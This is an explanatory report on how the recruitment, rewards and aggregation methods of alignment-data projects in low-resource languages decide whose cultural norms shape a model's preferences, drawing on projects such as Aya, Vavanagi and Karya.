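# Whose values enter alignment data when low-resource language communities supply it

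## How data from a language community shapes what a model prefers

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, most of it from the web. They then train it on a much smaller set of data, usually called alignment data, that shows how it should answer people. Alignment data consists of example answers, comparisons between answers, and labels for harm or offence, and people supply much of it. Anyone who writes, edits, rates or labels this data is a contributor, and contributors who rate or label it are also called annotators.

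A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Those who contribute data in such a language are often volunteers or members of a community project, and there may be very few of them. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) describes a set of tests of model behaviour in Urdu, which has more than 230 million speakers. Six people sorted, adapted and checked the tests. They came from different regions of Pakistan, but all were undergraduates and bilingual in English. When a group like this writes or judges answers for training, its ideas of what is kind, respectful or harmful enter the data along with its grammar.

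### Fluency and norms

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate a choice between two answers. One expresses hope that the user's faith will bring strength. The other reminds the user that healing takes time and doesn't mention religion. A model can write either answer in flawless Urdu or Igbo.

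A contributor who corrects a verb ending in either of two answers supplies fluency, and nearly all other speakers of the same variety would accept the correction. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) cites a foundation report's example of an error no speaker would defend, in which a model might render a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water". A contributor who picks the religious answer over the secular one supplies a norm, and other speakers can reasonably disagree. Zhang and colleagues put such choices to nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, substantial shares of participants leaned towards traditional answers and substantial shares towards secular ones. Some choices involve both fluency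 and norms. Choosing the polite form of "you", for example, is a matter of grammar and also a judgement about who deserves deference.

A model's ability in a language and its knowledge of a culture can vary separately. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked eight models questions in English and Igbo about kinship, funerals, proverbs and other parts of Igbo culture. A native speaker scored the cultural content of the written answers separately from the language. For most models, the cultural content was already poor in English, and switching to Igbo mainly lowered the language scores. The models were old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the scores are out of date. The finding that cultural and language scores move separately is more likely to last.

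The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models tested in *The Culture Within* (2026) could often pick out a local norm, but they still wrote by the Anglophone one unless the user supplied the context. The paper compares answers about five Anglophone countries with answers about 70 others. When the models wrote freely, their answers matched the documented local norm 22 to 26 percentage points more often for the Anglophone countries. When they only had to choose among options, the gap was at most 11 points.

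Alignment data is an obvious place to try to change that default, since its purpose is to set how a model answers without specific instructions, but some evidence suggests the effect may be limited. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites an Indian study in which models built for the region matched local norms no better than global models did, and further regional training did not close the gap. The Indian researchers attributed this to a shortage of culturally grounded text in the first stage of training.

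### How each kind of data carries norms

Instruction data teaches a model to imitate its contributors' answers. A contributor writes a prompt and a good answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of that answer. The model can pick up a norm this way even if no contributor states it. If most contributors who answer a prompt about bereavement mention God, the model will tend to mention God too.

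*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gives some evidence of how far this later training can change a model's preferences. It uses scenarios with two defensible courses of action, one that follows local custom and one that allows a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, or leave some food on the plate to signal satisfaction. Compared with their untuned versions, the tuned Llama model allowed the personal preference more often and the tuned Mistral model followed custom much more often. The comparison covers everything developers did after the first stage, so it cannot isolate the effect of instruction data, but it shows that the same general procedure can push models in opposite directions.

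Preference data takes a longer route. An annotator sees a prompt with two or more candidate answers, usually written by a model, and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits the recorded choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

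Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability, with equal scores giving a probability of one half. Once the reward model fits the choices, developers adjust the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty if its outputs differ too much from the original model's.

The formula has a single r for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared scale. If 70 of 100 annotators always choose the religious answer to the bereaved user and 30 always choose the secular one, the scores that fit best differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A different 100 people, each undecided and choosing the religious answer seven times in ten, would produce the same difference,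 so nobody can tell from the scores whether a community is divided or its members are individually undecided.

The next step, training the model on these scores, can widen the gap. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the model began by giving the two answers equal probability, with β at 1 it ends by giving the religious answer 70 per cent of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred it. With β at 5, it gives that answer 98.6 per cent of the time. Users will then almost never see the secular answer that 30 per cent of annotators preferred, although nobody decided to discount those annotators. Many projects go further and keep only the majority label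 for each comparison, which removes the minority's judgements before training starts. The main alternative is perspectivist annotation, which keeps and models the separate judgements.

Simple repairs to the formula leave the shared scale in place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version that gives each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the common ranking. Under that version, a person with different values looks much like a careless one. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, drops the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such training still produces one pooled ranking, which depends on whom the project sampled and which statistical model it used. If the project in the example had recruited in a more secular city, the two scores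 might have come out in the opposite order.

Developers use harm labels to decide what text to remove. Annotators mark texts as hateful, obscene or dangerous, and developers train a classifier to reproduce those marks on new text. They can then use it to screen what a finished model writes. Hashmat and colleagues used Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier that estimates the probability of harm in each of 14 categories. An answer counts as unsafe if any estimate passes a threshold. They applied the classifier to both English and Urdu answers, though they describe the risk framework behind its training data as Western and say it often misses harms specific to a region.

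Developers also use classifiers to decide which text a model learns from. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, review evidence that toxicity classifiers have racial and linguistic biases and that common quality filters throw out minority dialects. If annotators from one region mark a word as obscene, but people in another region use it in everyday conversation, the filter discards the second region's ordinary speech, and the finished model shows no visible sign of that decision.

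### Why projects turn to speakers

Researchers do not agree on what makes a language low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found four overlapping grounds for the term: political and economic history, a shortage of people or devices, a shortage of data and tools, and a community's lack of say over what others build for it. A language with many speakers can still be called low-resource. Papers in the review apply the term to Quechua, which has millions of speakers, and to Amharic, which has many more. The status can also vary by task. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) calls Persian "annotation-scarce" because many tasks lack usable labels, regardless of how much Persian is online. For alignment, a shortage of labels may matter more than a shortage of text, since web pages do not record which answer a reader would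 have preferred.

Low-resource languages have little text online to begin with. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while languages of poorer countries have a small presence even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Ziems and colleagues report that mC4, a widely used multilingual collection of web text, contains 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a ratio of 4.5 million to one.

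One inexpensive way round the shortage of data in low-resource languages is to translate English data. The Okapi project used a model to generate 158,000 English instructions and ChatGPT to translate them into 26 languages. When the annotators for *Pak3H* sorted three English sets for use in Pakistan, they judged 85 per cent of the items culturally neutral. The rest, which needed local changes or did not fit Pakistan at all, made up about 8 per cent of the general instructions, 16 per cent of the items about harm and 34 per cent of the questions testing truthfulness. A project that translates everything will therefore import the most unsuitable material where the content depends most on local facts and norms.

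A stronger objection to collecting local data is that English preference training already carries over to other languages. Hashmat and colleagues cite one study in which such training improved a model's answers across 23 languages, and another in which it cut the rate of toxic output in a small multilingual model from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent. This is a strong case for using existing English data to reduce gross toxicity. But neither study tested whether the answers suit local norms, and if English speakers' dislike of toxic text transfers, their other preferences presumably do too.

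Buying local judgements is difficult too. Ziems and colleagues note that commercial annotation platforms have limited coverage outside richer countries. Even well-funded projects can rely on very few annotators. Peking University hired 28 for PKU-SafeRLHF, a large set of safety preferences. *IndoPref* (2025) found many datasets for Indonesian, a national language, but none with human preference annotations. Projects therefore appeal to speakers themselves, as in Aya, a multilingual project whose volunteers wrote prompts and answers by hand.

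On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, and African and Indian groups such as Masakhane, Lelapa AI and Karya. The coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Its joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), calls for consent, open data and local ownership. The coalition's four areas of work are shared data, measurement of progress, working tools and safe delivery. They do not include disagreement among speakers of the same language. The members have yet to settle how they will govern the coalition.

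### Where some speakers come to count for more

Collecting alignment data involves a series of practical decisions, most of which look like logistics. The table lists them in the order they usually arise.

| Step | Decision | Whose values can gain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Where to look for contributors, and what to record about them | People who are online, schooled and close to the organisers |
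| Rewarding | Whether to offer money, credit or rankings, and for what | People with spare time, and the few who contribute most |
| Choosing language varieties | Which dialects and registers to accept as correct | Speakers of the standard form |
| Writing the tasks | Which prompts, candidate answers and definitions of harm to use | Authors of the guidelines, and developers of the model that wrote the candidates |
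| Checking quality | Which unusual judgements to reject as mistakes | Reviewers, and contributors who judge as they do |
| Combining judgements | Whether to vote, average or keep labels separate | The majority of annotators, who may be a minority of speakers |
| Training and testing | How hard to push the model, and which test counts as success | Developers and test writers |

Some of these biases are well documented. OpenAssistant is an open collection of conversations in 35 languages, and 89.1 per cent of its roughly 13,000 volunteers identified as male, according to Ziems and colleagues. In a survey reported in *Building Better* (2024), people who build datasets for less-resourced languages said that projects rely on the standard variety because well-funded institutions and established researchers hold the power. Recruiting more widely does not guarantee a wider range of values in the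 data. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites studies of paid annotation in which workers tended to put what they took to be the client's norms ahead of their own.

The order of the steps matters because each one works only with what the earlier ones pass on. If the model that writes the candidate answers offers the bereaved user only secular comfort, no annotator can record a preference for religious comfort, and no method of counting preferences will recover it. Even a project that recruited every kind of speaker would have to decide what to do when they disagree. Borah and colleagues also put their scenarios to people in five countries, and participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations set in their own culture.

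## Recruiting contributors and recording who they are

Most projects begin with the speakers their organisers can reach. Organisers can put out an open call for volunteers, ask a native-speaking colleague to recruit people they know, work through an existing community project, hire rural workers, or buy answers from a survey panel. Somebody has to confirm that the contributors speak the language well, and often somebody also has to assure contributors that the project can be trusted.

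| Way of recruiting | Whom it reaches first | Who vouches for the contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | People who are online, have spare time and follow technology | Mostly themselves, by stating which languages they know |
| Researchers' network with a native-speaker lead | The lead's students, colleagues, friends and relatives | The lead |
| Community-run project | Members of existing local groups | The people who run those groups |
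| Paid rural work | People who need income and can use a smartphone | The organisation that hires and trains them |
| Survey panel | People who have signed up to answer surveys | The panel company, from its own records |

### Open calls

Anyone could join OpenAssistant through its website and write, rate or rank messages. English and Spanish dominate the resulting dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) attributes the English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source developers, and the Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish machine learning. A few people with a large following can evidently have a large effect on how much data a language gets.

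Little is known about who the volunteers were. Ziems and colleagues report a male share of 89.1 per cent, which appears to come from a survey that the organisers announced on the project's Discord channel. Only 270 people, about 2 per cent of the volunteers, had answered by the time the paper came out, and all of them followed the channel closely enough to see the announcement. The survey counted each respondent once, however much they had written, but Kilcher and colleagues warn that a few heavy users supplied a significant part of the data.

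### The Aya project

Aya was designed to be multilingual from the start. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, ran the project for about a year and released the data in 2024. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of volunteers. Six Regional Leads, who came from the regions they led and were already active in Cohere's projects or other open science, selected 84 Language Ambassadors. The ambassadors had to be native speakers. They publicised the project, recruited others and dealt with problems specific to their language. Some languages had several ambassadors and others had none.

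Anyone could register and select the languages they knew. At first they needed a Discord account to sign in, but the organisers discovered that people in some countries couldn't use Discord or rarely did. When they added Google accounts as an alternative, registrations jumped in several new countries.

2,997 people in 119 countries registered. India had the most, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. Of those registered, 68.1 per cent identified as male and 28.5 per cent as female, and more than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35. The contributors produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. They wrote about two-thirds of the pairs from scratch and edited the rest from existing examples.

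Annotators were spread very unevenly across languages. The median language had 15. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the data, and Zulu and Sindhi had just one person each. The average annotator contributed on five days. English had the most annotators, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them. Burmese began with 35 keen volunteers, who withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar.

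Aya's demographic figures therefore describe the people who registered, and readers can learn very little from them about the people who wrote most of the data. Someone who signed up and never returned counts as much in the 68.1 per cent as the person who wrote all the Zulu examples. With only one contributor, the Zulu data must have a male share of either zero or 100 per cent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the data for some languages may represent the opinions or priorities of a particular contributor.

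Concentration also weakened Aya's quality checks. Annotators reviewed the work of others in the same language, which requires at least two of them. Sindhi had only one active annotator, so nobody else checked whether the Sindhi was good or whether its answers would seem reasonable to other speakers. The only assurance was that person's own statement of fluency. One person's misunderstanding can also affect many entries. One contributor misunderstood the format and made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that used a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. The organisers noticed this mistake because it concerned format, but an unusual view of how a daughter should address her father would have been much harder to spot.

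### Counting contributors by how much they supply

A headcount hides this kind of concentration. The effective number of contributors corrects for it by asking how many people, all contributing equally, would produce data as concentrated as the data in hand. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the data that each contributor supplied, then

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

N is 15 when 15 people contribute equally and 1 when one person supplies everything. Suppose 15 people work on a language, which is the median number per language in Aya. One supplies 60 per cent of the data, four supply 8 per cent each and ten supply 0.8 per cent each. The squared shares sum to 0.36 + 4 × 0.0064 + 10 × 0.000064 ≈ 0.386, so N is 1/0.386, or about 2.6. The project can truthfully report 15 contributors, but its data is about as concentrated as if two or three people had split the work evenly.

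The sum of squares, here 39 per cent, is the probability that two items drawn at random come from the same person, if the first is put back before the second is drawn.

Many projects publish only the share of the data that their most active contributor wrote. This share, s, gives a rough estimate of the effective number of contributors, N, which must lie between 1/s and 1/s². If the largest share is 60 per cent, N is between 1.7 and 2.8, however the other contributors divided the rest. In the 12 Aya languages where at most five people wrote everything, N cannot exceed five.

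A demographic table can mislead if it counts contributors without showing how much each wrote. If the ten people who contributed least in the same example are women and the other five are men, women make up two-thirds of the contributors but wrote 8 per cent of the data.

A high effective number of contributors does not guarantee a variety of views. Fifteen students from one campus who share the work equally give N = 15, even though they may agree about most things. Each role also needs its own effective number, because a reviewer who writes nothing can still decide which lines are kept.

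### Go-betweens

Other projects soon borrowed the idea of ambassadors from Aya. One was World Wide Dishes, a 2024 project that collected descriptions of local food and the customs around it to test image and language models for bias. By the end of a month-long campaign, it had 765 dishes associated with 106 countries. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) call such ambassadors participatory mediators. They belong to both the community and the project team, so they can vouch for each to the other.

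General appeals worked poorly, even when ambassadors made them. One ambassador kept posting on social media, but contributions grew less than she had hoped, so she began writing to people individually. Another had organised free AI classes in Lagos, Nigeria, for more than six years, and thought this was why people trusted that nobody would exploit them. The project did not pay contributors, so some ambassadors felt awkward asking friends and relatives to help and chose carefully whom to approach.

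Ambassadors also changed the project. They asked for a website that would work on slow mobile connections, and 62 per cent of contributors used a phone. They pointed out that contributors could read the translated consent form but not understand it. The organisers then wrote a short version with the ambassadors and explained terms such as "cookies". In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some contributors could not get online, the ambassador filled in the form for them.

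This gives one person a lot of influence over a country's data. The project's public ranking listed 103 dishes from 22 contributors for Nigeria, 85 from four contributors for Algeria, and 33 from a single contributor for the Philippines. Such influence may do only modest harm to a list of dishes, but it could badly skew a set of judgements about which answer is respectful, because an ambassador's friends are likely to resemble the ambassador. Nine of the paper's 11 authors are machine-learning researchers.

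Most of the evidence that mediators matter comes from the mediators themselves. Hall and colleagues analysed project documents and the written or recorded reflections of nine organisers, all of whom had served as ambassadors. Their account of what went wrong with mass appeals and consent forms is specific and believable, but it cannot show how contributors saw the ambassadors, or which people declined to take part because of who asked them.

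### When the community runs the project

Hula, an Austronesian language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers. Many of them keep in touch through a WhatsApp community with separate groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group were discussing long-running efforts to translate the Bible and wondered whether AI could speed up the work. One member with a technical background then built Vavanagi, a website where speakers translate English sentences into Hula. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) report in *Vavanagi* that 77 translators and four reviewers have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs.

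The project recruited the chat group's administrators as reviewers and its members as translators, so people who already knew one another vouched for each other. Members in the towns fund a prize pool for translators in the village.

Olewale and colleagues propose a five-level scale for comparing projects like this one. It depends on who started the project, who shaped its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who controls the data:

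1. Outsiders consult the community but run everything.
2. Community members supply data or feedback to a project that outsiders plan and control.
3. Members lead the daily work on a design that came from outside.
4. Outsiders start the project, but the community's priorities substantially change its goals and methods.
5. The community starts the project, runs it and governs the data.

Of the seven projects they compare, they place only Vavanagi at level 5. The scale is useful because people describe projects at every level as "community-based". But it measures only how much control the community has, not how widely its members share that control. At Vavanagi, one administrator chooses the English sentences and four reviewers judge the translations. A speaker who doesn't use WhatsApp, or who doesn't get on with the people who run the language group, may find it hard to take part.

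Many elders are less comfortable writing Hula than speaking it, but the site requires text. The developers have added voice recording and plan to let elders submit speech alone, which a second contributor would transcribe. Until then, the translators will tend to be people who type easily, although elders lead the reviewing.

Reviewers approved 91 per cent of sentences at the first attempt. Olewale and colleagues take this as a sign that translators and reviewers agree about quality. That is plausible for short everyday sentences, where most choices concern fluency, but one would also expect members of a single chat group to agree often. If the same four reviewers had to choose between a religious and a secular answer to a bereaved user, their agreement would be weak evidence of what the other 10,000 speakers would prefer. Local control would still have a practical advantage, because anyone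 who disliked the result would know where to complain.

### Paid work in rural India

Volunteering suits people who don't need to be paid for their time. Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work they do on a smartphone, instead recruits people from low-income communities who need the income. It designs its tasks for remote areas and for people with little digital experience, including women whose families or communities restrict their movement outside the home. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports 134,565 workers by January 2026, 58.1 per cent of them women. This pool is very different from Aya's or OpenAssistant's. However, the total includes everyone who has joined the platform, so, like Aya's registrations, it doesn't show who did most of the work.

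Karya's Project Sanmati deliberately recruited women. Over two and a half years, 20,000 low-income women in eight states helped define and identify gender bias in six Indian languages, and the project produced more than 15,000 sentences for testing. Recruiting only women makes sense for learning what women experience as bias, but learning what Hindi speakers in general find acceptable would require recruiting men as well.

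A smaller study with Karya shows why recruiting a neglected group is not enough. For *Akal Badi ya Bias*, Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) wanted to collect examples of gender-biased Hindi. They first used 100 biased English sentences to search 10 million Hindi sentences for the closest matches. Two of the researchers read 200 of the matches and judged about 20 per cent to be biased. Several other methods also gave disappointing results, so the team asked rural, low-income women for help.

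A first round of fieldwork used activities and plays to draw out a shared definition of gender bias and to collect examples. The participants were poor rural women, but they differed on what counts as bias, so a project that hires one such woman cannot assume that her views represent the rest.

In a second round, the women rated how biased machine-written sentences were, using best-worst scaling, in which annotators compare several items and pick the extremes. The method had shown promising results with urban annotators, but the rural women found it too complex. A project that changes whom it recruits usually has to change the task as well. If the researchers had looked only at the ratings, they might have blamed careless annotators and gone back to urban ones.

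Even when a task is well designed, annotators may have little influence over the values in the data. Ziems and colleagues note that managers and clients often choose which values the labels should reflect. Recruiting rural workers adds rural judgement to the data only when the instructions allow them to use it.

### Survey panels

Survey companies already have their members' details when a project starts, so a researcher can order a sample with set proportions of men and women, age groups and regions. This is very hard to do with volunteers. National samples, such as those Zhang and colleagues used in five countries, are the best evidence so far of how much people in a country disagree about a model's answers.

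Survey panels hardly exist for most low-resource languages. Where they do, a sample can match the census on age and sex and still consist entirely of people who answer surveys online. No one from the community vouches for the panelists or the project. That may encourage frankness on sensitive subjects, because a contributor related to a community ambassador might hesitate to give an answer the ambassador would dislike.

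### Quotas and their costs

A quota fixes in advance how many contributors will come from each group. Without quotas, open calls attracted mostly young men, and ambassadors recruited people they knew. If men and women in a community tend to prefer different answers, and 70 per cent of the annotators are men, a majority vote will usually select the answer men prefer. For a widely spoken language such as Hindi or Urdu, recruiting by quota mainly takes money and effort.

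A small community has too few contributors to represent each demographic group well. Dividing them by gender, three age bands, and village or town gives 12 groups. Aya's median of 15 annotators would leave about one person in each group, so a single contributor would have to represent all young women in towns, for example. Even Vavanagi's 77 translators would average only about six per group, and dividing them further by religion or clan would make the groups smaller.

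Organisers can instead weight the contributors they have, but the result then relies more heavily on the few people in an under-represented group. Suppose 12 men and three women contribute equally, and the organisers weight their judgements so that each sex counts for half. Each woman then carries a sixth of the total weight and each man a twenty-fourth, so half of the result depends on the three women. With these weights, the formula for N gives an effective number of 9.6, down from 15.

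It may also be unclear what the quota should match. Olewale and colleagues observe that older Hula speakers are the most fluent but have the least digital experience, while the reverse is true of younger speakers. A quota that matched the ages of the whole community would recruit many weaker speakers, while one that matched the most fluent speakers would favour older people and perhaps their views on marriage and obedience. Outsiders have no good basis for choosing between the two, and the community may be divided.

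Reporting who contributors are can also compromise their privacy. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), an early example of thorough reporting, includes an appendix that breaks down the people who rated its model's answers by age, gender, ethnicity, household income, sexual orientation and education. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Readers can see whose judgements these were, and nobody could identify an individual from the percentages. The same tables for Vavanagi's four reviewers would amount to four personal profiles, and everyone in the chat group knows who the reviewers are. The danger grows if a project also publishes disaggregated labels, meaning each annotator's separate judgements before any vote, because neighbours could then work out how a particular person had judged a text about religion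 or homosexuality.

Quotas on people also don't limit how much each person contributes. A project with equal numbers of men and women can still take nearly all its data from two of the men. Capping each person's share at, say, 20 per cent would keep the effective number of contributors at five or more. But a cap would have left Aya with no Zulu or Sindhi. Data for a language in that position is probably worth publishing with a clear warning, particularly if people use it for grammar and vocabulary rather than as a guide to what speakers want.

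World Wide Dishes took a middle approach that small projects could copy. Its ambassadors watched the contributions come in, pointed out missing regions and cultures, and made extra efforts to reach them. This approach needs no fixed categories, and local people decide which gaps matter. But it depends on ambassadors noticing the gaps, and they are least likely to notice the absence of people they never meet.

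On balance, quotas make sense for large languages and for tasks about norms, but they add little when contributors are correcting spelling. In a small or endangered language, a project will usually do better to recruit from underrepresented groups, limit any one person's share of the data where it can, and state who is missing.

### What to record

Organisers need to collect this information while they are still in touch with contributors, because they can rarely reconstruct it afterwards. Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025), in *Hotter and Colder*, studied comments on an Icelandic blogging site that showed no demographic details of its users. Icelandic surnames reveal gender more often than names in most languages do, since many end in "-son" or "-dóttir", yet 14,280 of the 24,193 names they examined had neither ending.

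Contributors should also describe themselves, because existing records can be wrong about the people a project is likely to overlook. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) compares the gender that 1,047 members of the survey panel Prolific reported with the gender Prolific had on file. The two matched in 96.75 per cent of cases. But 24 of the 34 mismatches were people who chose an answer other than male or female, and Prolific had recorded them all as one or the other. Only 25 participants gave such an answer, so a researcher who relied on Prolific's records would have missed nearly all of them.

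Aya asked for country of residence, languages, dialects, gender and age range. That was more than many projects ask, though only 6.6 per cent of users named a dialect. Some of the others may have skipped the question, or may not have thought of their own speech as a dialect. For alignment data, a fuller record would cover:

- where contributors grew up as well as where they live now, which language varieties they use, and with whom;
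- gender, age band and schooling, along with any division that local people consider relevant to the task, such as religion or caste, with every question optional and room for people to answer in their own words;
- how they joined, including who invited them and whether they are a relative, student or employee of an organiser;
- what they did, with a code in place of their name on every item they wrote, edited, rated or reviewed;
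- who wrote the guidelines and who could overrule a contributor's judgement.

How someone joined may explain more than their age or gender does, but it is easy to leave out. Ten annotators from one ambassador's family are a much narrower group than a table of their ages would suggest. With the codes, a project can calculate effective numbers and report each demographic share both by number of people and by amount of data supplied. If Aya had done this for each language, readers could have seen whether the women who registered also wrote much of the data.

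A project can collect these details without publishing them. World Wide Dishes stored personal details separately from the dishes, accepted anonymous entries, and named contributors only with their explicit consent. A project can also keep the full record private, release only broad totals, and merge any group so small that its members could be recognised. The Coalition on Digital Impact's announcement, *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, recommends that communities keep ownership of their language data and govern its use. For contributor records, that would mean agreeing with the community, before recruiting begins, on who may see them. For a language with a single contributor, it may mean publishing the count but no personal details.

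## Paying and rewarding contributors

Rewards influence whether contributors stay with a project and what they submit. Cieri argues in *Novel Incentives in Language Resource Development* that each kind of incentive attracts a different workforce, which needs its own tasks and checks. One of his examples is the Fuman Kaitori Center, which collects consumers' complaints about products. It awards points worth money, based partly on a review's length, and has to remove duplicate and empty posts. Those posts are easy to spot, but in alignment data, an answer written to please a reviewer can look exactly like a sincere one.

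### Unpaid volunteers

Volunteers can produce a large amount of data. LibriVox, whose members record themselves reading out-of-copyright books, had more than 57,000 hours of speech by March 2016. Cieri estimates that this took at least 229,000 hours of unpaid work and would have cost over $28 million to produce professionally. But about 86 per cent of the recordings were in English, because volunteers choose work that interests them.

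In Aya, contributors' interests shaped the content. Singh and colleagues say that contributors were motivated by community, identity and social justice rather than money. They supplied more examples in Malagasy (14,597) than in any other language. Telugu volunteers added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find, because chatbots knew so little about them. Someone paid per item might well have chosen something quicker. The result is valuable, but what people most want to preserve is not a representative sample of what they believe. A volunteer who loves classical verse may also hold more traditional views on marriage or religion than their neighbours do.

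Aya's organisers sent gifts to their most committed volunteers. They found no carrier that could deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

*Building Better* surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who had worked on more than 70 low-resource languages between them. Over 67 per cent said they had gone without proper credit at least once. Some were offered company merchandise for months of work. Organisers had told junior researchers that joining a language community was prestigious and would look good on a CV, or that helping speakers of their language was reward enough. Among respondents who had spent from a day to more than a month annotating, 40 per cent reported negative experiences.

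The survey went out through social media, direct emails and the online groups of language-technology researchers, with an acknowledged risk of selection bias. People with a grievance had more reason to reply, and a village translator with no links to research would probably never have seen it. The 67 per cent therefore shows that going uncredited is common among people who know the field well, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens to contributors in general. Unpaid work also skews the dataset towards the values of people who can afford months without income, because those who can't drop out.

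### Points and leaderboards

Aya had a public leaderboard with daily, weekly and cumulative scores, which contributors could filter by language. They earned two points for writing a new example. For an existing example, they earned one point for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. A contributor could therefore earn more by rating an example and changing a few words in its prompt and answer than by writing a new one.

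Contributors still wrote about two-thirds of the released examples from scratch, so the points alone didn't determine their choices. The released data understates the amount of editing because the organisers left out edits that changed fewer than five characters in total. That rule keeps out near-duplicates, but it could also discard a correction from a familiar pronoun to a polite one.

The points measured only quantity, so the organisers added a quality score about halfway through the project. This Aya Score was the average rating that other annotators in the same language gave a contributor's examples, and it appeared on the leaderboard. Afterwards, answers became markedly longer, and contributors submitted more of both new and edited examples.

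A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the score caused either change. The organisers were also urging contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, which could have lengthened the answers even without the score. Only a small fraction of contributors took part for the whole project, so the people answering also changed. The mix of languages may have shifted as well, and answer length varies greatly by language. Yoruba answers were on average 2,516 per cent longer than their prompts, while Japanese answers were 31 per cent shorter. The organisers could have isolated the score's effect by introducing it first in some randomly chosen languages and comparing those with the rest.

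Singh and colleagues also found a weak correlation of 0.27 between the length of an example and how often reviewers approved it. Length accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in approval (0.27 squared). They take the correlation as a reason to favour longer examples, but the project had already told contributors that long answers were desirable, so the reviewers may only have been applying that advice.

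Speakers have norms about how much to say. Some would offer a bereaved user one customary phrase and find three paragraphs intrusive. If contributors rise in the rankings by writing more, the model learns the organisers' preference for long answers along with the speakers' language.

Peer ratings also give power to whoever the peers are. In many Aya languages a handful of people did most of the work, so two or three of them could largely decide how good everyone else appeared. Some projects give certain contributors this kind of power formally. In TWB Voice, a speech-collection project, contributors who pass certain thresholds become "trusted linguists", who check other people's recordings, according to CLEAR Global's *6.4 Strategies to keep people involved*. The project also combines payment with public recognition, and CLEAR Global's *6.3 Approaches to community engagement* describes the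 leaderboard challenges and collection marathons that its organisers used to build excitement. Promoting contributors who pass thresholds is a sensible way to find reliable checkers of speech, but in a project that collected judgements about respect or harm, it would give the people with the most spare time authority over everyone else's judgements.

### Pay per item and bonuses after validation

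Karya, an Indian organisation that recruits low-income workers, offers some of the best-known pay rates in the field. NDTV reported in February 2026 that it paid $5 an hour for reading sentences aloud, $10 for subtitling and other advanced tasks, and up to $25 for the most technical language work. Karya says it has paid more than $3.2 million in wages, and that wages in 2025 were 6.8 times those in 2024. The total averages about $24 for each person who has joined, which is less than five hours' pay at the basic rate. Some have earned far more, including a data validator in Arunachal Pradesh who had made $3,000.

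In its entry for a 2026 competition, MIT Solve's *Karya*, Karya says it pays 20 times the local minimum wage on average. The multiple depends heavily on which minimum wage is used. Wisemonk, a company that helps employers hire in India, puts the central government's rate for unskilled work at about $1.08 an hour, so Karya's $5 an hour is between four and five times that. A multiple of 20 roughly fits the national floor of 178 rupees a day, which is only advisory. Minimum wages are also rising. Karnataka, where Karya is based, raised its rates in May 2026, in some cases by nearly 60 per cent (Manoharan, Das and Varughese, 2026, *Karnataka introduces major minimum wage reforms despite ongoing legal uncertainty*). Karya's pay is still generous by local standards, especially as 72 per cent of its workers say they had no income before.

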